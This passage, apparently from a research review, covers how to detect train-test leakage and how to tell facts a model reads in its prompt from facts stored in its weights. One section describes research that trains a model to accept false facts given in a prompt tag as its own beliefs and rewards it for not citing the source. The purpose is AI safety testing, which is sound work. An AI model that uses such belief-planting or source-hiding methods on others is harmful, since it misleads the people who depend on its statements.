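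The gap was probably larger than the published one. For each fine-tuning run, Park and colleagues reported the best accuracy from 11 points in training, and the accuracy of plain fine-tuning almost always dropped to zero by the end. However, most questions include a tempting answer that would be right if the news were false, such as Usain Bolt for the fastest man over 100 metres. These answers lower scores when the prompt leaves out the news, which raises the context gain.

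Self-QA nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding for the larger models. In this method, the model reads a news item, writes questions about it and answers them, and then trains on those questions and answers without the item. Each item has 1,024 such conversations, so some are likely to resemble the test questions closely. The result shows that a model can teach itself to answer questions about a text, but under the rule that Zhu and colleagues follow, the training conversations count as QA pairs about the evaluation content.

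Two side effects show how the prompt and the weights interact. When Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer in the training data, the models learned almost nothing. Training then minimises

−log p(answer | news item, question),

and a model that can read the answer off the item already makes this small, so little remains to change its weights. The other effect concerns the context gain itself. As fine-tuning improved answers without the item, it sometimes made answers with the item worse, though longer training often reversed this. A shrinking context gain may therefore mean that the model has learned the facts, that it has become worse at reading them, or both.

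### Acting on a fact and believing it

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a fact in the prompt work like a fact in the weights. Researchers who want a model to believe something false for a safety test can use synthetic document fine-tuning, but they must then train a new model for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one Qwen3-8B model on documents about many false facts, with a special tag before each document that contained its fact. They then tested the model by putting facts it had never trained on in the tag.

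A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source. In one test, the original model acted on a false fact in 30 percent of its responses, but only 8 percent of all responses did so without mentioning where the fact came from. An ordinary conflict test would score the full 30 percent as following the prompt, although in most of those responses the model may just have been accepting a premise.

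On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. The trained model also drew conclusions from the facts it was given. For example, one question asks for the height above sea level of Canada's capital when a tag says that the capital is New York City and that it is in the Himalayas. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model often came close to models fine-tuned on the particular fact. It gave up the false fact more readily than those models when a user challenged it, and it did worse on events dated after its original training.

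The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the belief rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets. Sutradhar and Roger also ran a form of context removal, asking about false facts without the tag. At the learning rate they chose, the model treated these facts as true no more often than before training. At higher learning rates, it treated them as true even without the tag, presumably because training had also stored them in its weights.

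To look for hidden doubt, the researchers translated the model's hidden states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model's states yielded many more of these terms for a false fact than the trained model's did. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for not mentioning the tag, which raised the belief rate on most tests. They caution that this stage may have taught the model only to stop citing the prompt.

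### When training favours the prompt or the weights

Whether a model relies on its prompt also depends on how it was trained, and researchers have studied this with small networks that learn to label images. Using the prompt is called in-context learning, and using associations stored during training is called in-weights learning. In 2022, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* described two tests that distinguish them. Each sequence showed a network eight handwritten characters with their labels, then one more character to label.

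The test of in-context learning used characters that were absent from training and randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, so only the context could reveal the answer. The test of in-weights learning used familiar characters and left the final one out of the context. In-context learning improved when the same character tended to recur within a sequence and when there were more kinds of character, but in-weights learning got worse. A single network could do both when a few characters were very common and many were rare, much like words in a language.

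Another early study, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), found that networks trained on artificial data relied more on rules when they generalised from their weights and more on similar examples when they generalised from the context. Models trained on natural language, especially larger ones, relied on rules more than those networks did when they generalised from the context.

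Researchers still use the pair of tests. For example, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses sequences of rare tokens for one test and sequences of common tokens without the relevant pair for the other. But *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that two tests can miss what a network is doing, and used four. In the table, the network must label character X, having learned in training that X has label 24 and character Y has label 25.

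| Test | What the context shows | What a correct answer or choice reveals |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | X is 0, Y is 1 | "0" requires the context |
| No help | Neither X nor label 24 | "24" requires the weights alone |
| Label only | Another character has label 24 | "24" requires the weights, but the context can narrow the choice |
| Swapped labels | X is 25, Y is 24 | "25" follows the context, "24" follows the weights |

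In-context learning appeared early in training and later faded. The network instead learned to pick out the label in the context that matched its training. It scored 98.7 percent on the label-only test and chose the trained label almost every time when the labels were swapped. It hardly ever did better than chance when the context gave no help, so it had not switched to pure in-weights learning.

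This network shows a serious problem with using context gain as evidence of inference. It takes the pairing of character and label from memory and needs the context only to see which labels are available. Removing the context would still reduce its accuracy from nearly perfect to about chance, and the large gain would wrongly suggest that it reads the pairing from the context. A language model could do the same with names it half remembers. A conflicting-fact test would detect this, because the model would pick the remembered name even when the prompt assigned it to someone else.

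Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, used conflicting answers to measure which strategy wins. They calculated

preference for the context = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights),

where E_context is the error measured against the answer the context implies, and E_weights the error against the answer that training implies. A value near 1 means that the network follows the context. They varied how quickly the correct answers changed during training and how accurate the examples in the context were.

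Networks relied on their weights when the answers stayed the same, and on the context when the answers kept changing and the examples were accurate. When labels for handwritten characters never changed and the examples were always right, the network relied more on the context, although both strategies worked. Ku and colleagues suggest that a network first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn, even if another is better in the long run. Networks sometimes switched from the context to the weights on the character task, and in the opposite direction on a task that involved predicting points on a wave.

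## What can still leak and how to check for it

A researcher can leave out every question-answer pair about the evaluation content and still misjudge what a model learned by reading it. For example, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents from FictionalQA, their dataset of invented events, but on none of its question-answer pairs. The models still became better at answering questions about events they had never read about.

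### How FictionalQA works

GPT-4o wrote the material in stages:

1. It wrote 100 seed events, each a short paragraph. To vary the events, the prompt gave it a year and some random words, and told it to avoid science-fiction themes such as time travel.
2. It expanded each seed into a "fictsheet", a structured list of people, places, dates, events and reasons.
3. It turned each fictsheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.
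4. It wrote five questions with short answers about each of the 1,500 documents.
5. It tried to answer each of the 7,500 questions, once without the document and once with it, and graded its own answers.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document and removed exact repeats, which left 3,036 questions. Some of these still share an answer. For example, "Where was the first pilot test of the Ring of Silence Protocol conducted?" and "Where was the sound-absorbing moat first implemented?" come from different documents about the same event, and the answer to both is Lake Ypsilon.

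The researchers then divided the documents in three ways.

| Split | Documents left out of training | Could the model have read the tested fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Everything about a third of the events | No |
| Document | One document in each style for every event | Yes, in another document about the event |
| Style | All documents in one style, such as news | Yes, in another style |

About 5 percent of the training examples were fictional documents, and the rest were ordinary web text. The researchers tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with the event split.

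| Questions | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,984 about events in training | 31.9 | 45.3 | 13.4 |
| 1,052 about events left out | 30.5 | 43.4 | 12.9 |

The model gained almost as much on events it had never read about as on events in its training documents. The gains differ by half a point, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this test provides no clear evidence that the model learned any facts from the documents. Anyone who tested only the events in training would probably have concluded that it had learned many.

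Other results suggest that the model learned some facts from training. It predicted the correct answers better after training with the document split, which covers every event, than with the event split.

### Why scores rose on unread events

A copy of Llama-3.2-1B trained only on the web text, with the same settings, did not improve on the fictional questions. More training in general therefore doesn't explain the rise, and something in the fictional documents must have helped. This control can't show what it was, because the web text differs from the fictional documents in both style and content.

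Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that the models learned general patterns in the documents more than individual facts. They also suspect that documents about different events have more in common than they intended. GPT-4o wrote all of the text, and it tends to reuse names and phrases. For example, the answer options for a question about an entrepreneur with AI-driven ice cream carts include both a Lila Sorvino and a Dr. Lila Harrington. A language model trained on many of GPT-4o's stories may learn which names and phrases are likely to appear in another one.

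The researchers looked for such overlap directly. They took the questions that Llama newly answered correctly after training, and compared the documents behind those in the training set with the documents behind those in the held-out set. They measured the overlap between two sets of words or names, A and B, as

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

For names, the similarity was 0.058. For other groups of questions, including those the model never got right, it ranged from 0.022 to 0.066. Shared names therefore don't explain why the model improved on some held-out questions and not others, and neither do shared words. But comparing vocabulary would miss more general patterns, such as the kind of answer a question requires.

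Such patterns were useful because the wrong options were answers to other questions. A small model had picked them to fit the question grammatically, but they often didn't. One held-out question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Llama chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" afterwards. It hadn't been trained on any text about the Waterfall Whisper, but it only needed to learn that the answer to a "who" question is usually a person.

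"Western and Eastern" was an option in about a third of the questions, and the untrained model often chose it. Llama had previously chosen this phrase in 54 of the 183 held-out questions that it newly answered correctly. Even without these cases, the model learned to answer 19.1 percent of the held-out questions it had initially got wrong, compared with 21.0 percent of the training questions.

The test without documents didn't catch the problem because it used a different format. GPT-4o had to produce an answer or admit that it didn't know, whereas Llama could rule out absurd options. Ruling out options probably also explains why Llama scored above 30 percent before training, when guessing would give 25 percent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues have since released a version in which a newer model wrote the wrong options with the document in view, but their published experiments use the old ones.

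The invented families are much less vulnerable to this kind of leak because their generator draws names uniformly. A generator's style becomes a problem when it narrows the possible answers, which happens when a language model writes the content or the test offers only a few options.

### The same facts on both sides

The event split at least kept the events apart, whereas a split by individual example can put the same fact on both sides.

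*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports leakage in its own dataset, EDB-Bio. Each example has a target measurement and a pool of other measurements that may serve as evidence. With a random split, the target of a test example can appear in the evidence pool of a training example, so a model may see the target's result during training. This affects 0.6 percent of test examples from one source, 10.1 percent from another and 53.2 percent from a third, which contains records of links between genetic variants and traits.

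The rate is high in the genetic data partly because the researchers filled each pool with closely related records to stop models from answering by recognising the target's identity. Splitting by target would solve the problem for the first two sources. For the genetic data, the researchers suggest making the pools after the split and leaving out the test measurements.

Questions can also be connected through their answers. The answer to "Who is the wife of Gregory?" is Noah, who is the subject of "Who is the friend of Noah?" *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between a model's memory and a tool's output, puts such questions in the same group and keeps each group on one side of the split. Of its 605 candidate questions, 412 were connected to at least one other, so a random split would have separated many of them.

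Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, studied whether a model can combine medical facts into longer chains than it was trained on. They generated questions from paths through a knowledge graph, a network of facts written as triples. The training paths had one to three links, and the test paths had two to five. In the main text, they describe a "strict separation" of the two sets by path and entity, but in an appendix they explain that they deliberately let the sets share some entities and single triples so that the test covers enough of medicine.

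Most of the test questions share at least one triple with a training question. The model answered 82.0 percent correctly when there was no overlap and 78.4 percent when three consecutive triples matched. Kansal and Jha see this as evidence that the model learned to combine facts rather than memorise paths. But only 1.0 percent of the 3,675 test questions, or about 37, had three matching triples, so the 78.4 percent score has a margin of error of about 13 points. These questions also have at least three links, while the questions without overlap can include easier ones with only two.

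The overlap count is also incomplete because it records only the longest run of triples that a test question shares with a single training question. If three training questions each contain a different link of a test path, the count is one, even though the model has trained on all three links. A test of combining facts can allow a model to know each fact separately, but training paths of two or three links also give the model practice in combining those facts with others. Wang and colleagues' small model could combine facts only after this kind of practice.

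### Leaks through the making of the data

Training tasks can also be derived from a benchmark without copying any of it. In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained software agents on SWE-smith, a set of tasks in which an agent repairs deliberately broken code, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks. They traced copied repositories back to their original names and found that none of the 131 training repositories was among the 12 in the test.

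This search for shared repositories is careful, but Kang and colleagues point out that it can't establish that the training tasks are independent of the test. The language model that wrote SWE-smith's tasks had been shown a problem description from SWE-bench Verified as an example of style. The training tasks may therefore resemble the test in their wording, which the search would not detect. The effect on the study's main results is probably small, because the study compares schedules for the same training on the same data.

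Their other training set, SETA-Env, contains 4,567 command-line tasks for an agent. Its creators made 1,312 of these by changing the difficulty or setting of earlier tasks. Kang and colleagues treat a task and its descendants as one family and never split a family between the training and development sets. If a task turns out to derive from the benchmark, they exclude its whole family.

A leak can also come through the researcher's own work. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built an agent that answers business questions from a database. The agent should ask what the user means when a question is ambiguous, and it recognises such questions partly with a handwritten list of synonyms. Lee found that five phrases in this list appeared in none of the development or validation questions but matched all 16 ambiguous questions in the 80-question test.

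The phrases could only have come from the test. Lee removed them before running the test, confirmed that the list gave identical results without them on all the development and validation questions, and added an automatic check for phrases that match only test questions. But Lee doesn't claim that this made the test clean again. The phrases show that the test's content had reached the list's author during development, when it could have influenced other decisions about the agent's design. The training and test questions came from fully separate templates, so a check of the data alone would have found nothing wrong.

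### Choosing the model with the test

Even if the training data contain no leak, a researcher who chooses the model with the best test score is using the test answers. Zhu and colleagues trained their models for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the corpus, and generally reported the epoch with the highest accuracy for each setting. They did this because the best number of epochs depends on how many paragraphs describe each family. But they don't mention using a separate set of families to choose the epoch, so they seem to have used the evaluation questions both to select the model and to score it.

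Chance makes some checkpoints look better than they are, and choosing the maximum favours those. If M equally good checkpoints had independent errors, then for M = 10 the

expected inflation ≈ 1.54 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. With 500 questions, this is about 3.4 points at an accuracy of 50 percent and 1.5 points at 95 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes.

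This is too little to change the main results. The gap between implied facts and in-context questions at 2,000 training families is far larger, and no number of epochs raised the in-context scores. Choosing the best epoch also can't explain why accuracy on implied facts falls as the number of families grows, since it would tend to hide that fall.

Checkpoint selection matters more when scores change a lot during training. In Zhu and colleagues' models, accuracy on stated facts rose and then fell with further training, so the reported peak is higher than the score of a typical checkpoint. The best epoch may also differ between tests. If the researchers chose it separately for each test, the scores reported for a setting may not all come from the same checkpoint.

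When Kang and colleagues compare models after a fixed amount of computation, they avoid much of this problem by scoring the latest checkpoint completed within that budget, even if an earlier one did better.

### What overlap audits catch and miss

Many researchers support a claim of no leakage by automatically comparing their training and test data. The simplest audits compare identifiers, but these can miss real overlap or report overlap that doesn't exist. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) concerns a model that checks translations of problems into formal language. No problem identifier in its test data occurs in its training data, but 298 of the 950 test items have exactly the same problem text as a training item. In the forecasting dataset examined in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), each part of the data numbers its questions separately, so different parts share identifiers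 in 429 cases, but the two questions and their answers are different in every case.

Other audits compare short runs of words, called n-grams. *BRIEF-Pro* (2025), which trains a model to shorten long documents, uses runs of five words:

overlap = |G₅(test text) ∩ G₅(training text)| / |G₅(test text)|,

where G₅ is the set of all five-word runs in a text. For each test text, it takes the highest overlap with any training text, then averages these maxima over the test. The averages are all below 0.1, and the paper concludes that there is little or no overlap. But an average can hide a few serious cases. If 5 percent of the test texts were exact copies and the others had an overlap of 0.02, the average would still be only about 0.07.

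The measure can also rank questions in the wrong order. "Who is the wife of Gregory Joel Henderson?" contains four five-word runs. The harmless training question "Who is the wife of Edward Dane Burke?" shares one of them, for an overlap of 0.25. The leaking question "Gregory Joel Henderson is the husband of who?" has an overlap of zero.

Searching for longer runs of shared words produces fewer false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, compared about 6.07 million training examples with six benchmarks and found no exact duplicates. Fewer than 1 percent of the test questions in five of the benchmarks shared a run of 13 words with the training data, but in MATH-hard, a set of difficult math problems, 20.8 percent did. Math problems reuse standard phrases and expressions, so Chanda and colleagues treat these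 matches as cases to examine, not confirmed leaks.

For some sources, they can rule out leaks by date, which is stronger evidence than any search. Several of their training collections date from 2021 or earlier, and three of the benchmarks consist of material that people or programs first wrote in 2023, so those collections can't contain those benchmarks' questions in any wording. For a later collection, they used a version whose creators had removed benchmark questions, but they don't consider this proof that none remain, because the removal program can miss matches.

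Comparing meanings finds overlap that comparing exact wording misses. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) examines datasets for linking names in biomedical texts to standard concepts. In one of them, CellLink, the training and development sets share only 9.1 percent of exact names but 40.6 percent of the underlying concepts.

A language model can also judge meaning, but it may count too much as leakage. Aperstein and colleagues checked whether their passages gave away the person, place or event that a model was supposed to identify. A search for known names and aliases flagged 0.10 percent of the passages. GPT-4o, using a broader definition of leakage, flagged 6.8 percent of a sample of 500. The true rate is uncertain because some of the clues GPT-4o flagged may be legitimate evidence.

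When an audit finds overlap, the researcher can measure its effect by rescoring the model without the affected questions, although this can't measure the effect of overlap the audit missed. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* reports a detection score of 0.961 on the full test and 0.955 on the 652 items whose problem text doesn't occur in training, so the copied text barely affected the result.

### A checking procedure

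Each check misses some leaks, so a researcher needs to run several. The following steps apply to an experiment like the one with invented families, and most also work with other data.

1. Compare the entities in the two sets before training, and replace any evaluation name that already occurs in the training content. If the data come from a graph or from earlier tasks, compare links and ancestors too. This detects repeated entities, shared facts and training tasks descended from the test. A search for phrases in prompts and word lists that match only test questions can detect leaks through the researcher.

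2. Give the whole test to the untrained model, in its final format. A score above the guessing rate means that the model already knows some of the answers or can rule out some of the options. This step is useful only for pretrained models, because a model with random weights can't answer anything.

3. Train a control model on unrelated content from the same generator, with the same number of documents and QA pairs, and give it the test. Any improvement over the untrained model must come from the generator's style, the question format or common answers, since the control has read nothing about the tested facts. A control trained on web text would not detect the influence of the generator's style.

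4. Train another model on the study's own training content and QA pairs, but replace the evaluation texts with the same amount of text about other invented facts. If it clearly outscores the control, the training content probably contains information about the answers. The

   contribution of the evaluation texts = accuracy with them − accuracy without them.

In the family experiment, a model without the evaluation texts should correctly answer essentially none of the 1,000 questions about implied facts. Even two correct answers would suggest a leak or a programming error.

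5. Add a known dose of leaked pairs. Fine-tune separate models with QA pairs about 1, 5 and 20 percent of the evaluation families, for example, and see how the scores change. If the pairs help only with the questions they leak, the

   rise in the score = share of questions leaked × rise in accuracy on those questions.

If 5 percent of the questions leak and accuracy on them rises from 40 to 95 percent, the overall score rises by only 2.75 points. Two training runs with different random seeds could differ by that much, and if they do, the researcher can't detect a supervised leak of this size from the overall score. The researcher can also run the overlap audits on the doses to see whether the audits find the planted pairs.

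The effect of a training dose needs testing on the same model as the main experiment, because models can respond differently to the same dose. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied how often training sentences linked fictional people to particular institutions, from 2 to 28 of the 40 sentences about each person. They then measured how far mentioning an institution shifted a model's preference towards the person linked to it more often in training, even when the prompt linked it equally to both candidates. With equal exposure, the shift was close to zero in all three models. At the highest dose, it was 0.064 for Llama-3.2-3B and about nine times as large, 0.564, for Ministral-3-3B, although both had trained on the same number of sentences.

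6. Choose the checkpoint on separate data. Generate a third set of families for development, include their texts in pretraining, and make no QA pairs about them for fine-tuning. Use these families to choose the number of epochs and all other settings, then run the final test once. If the chosen model does clearly better on the development families than on the test families, the difference is an estimate of how much selecting on the test would have inflated its score.
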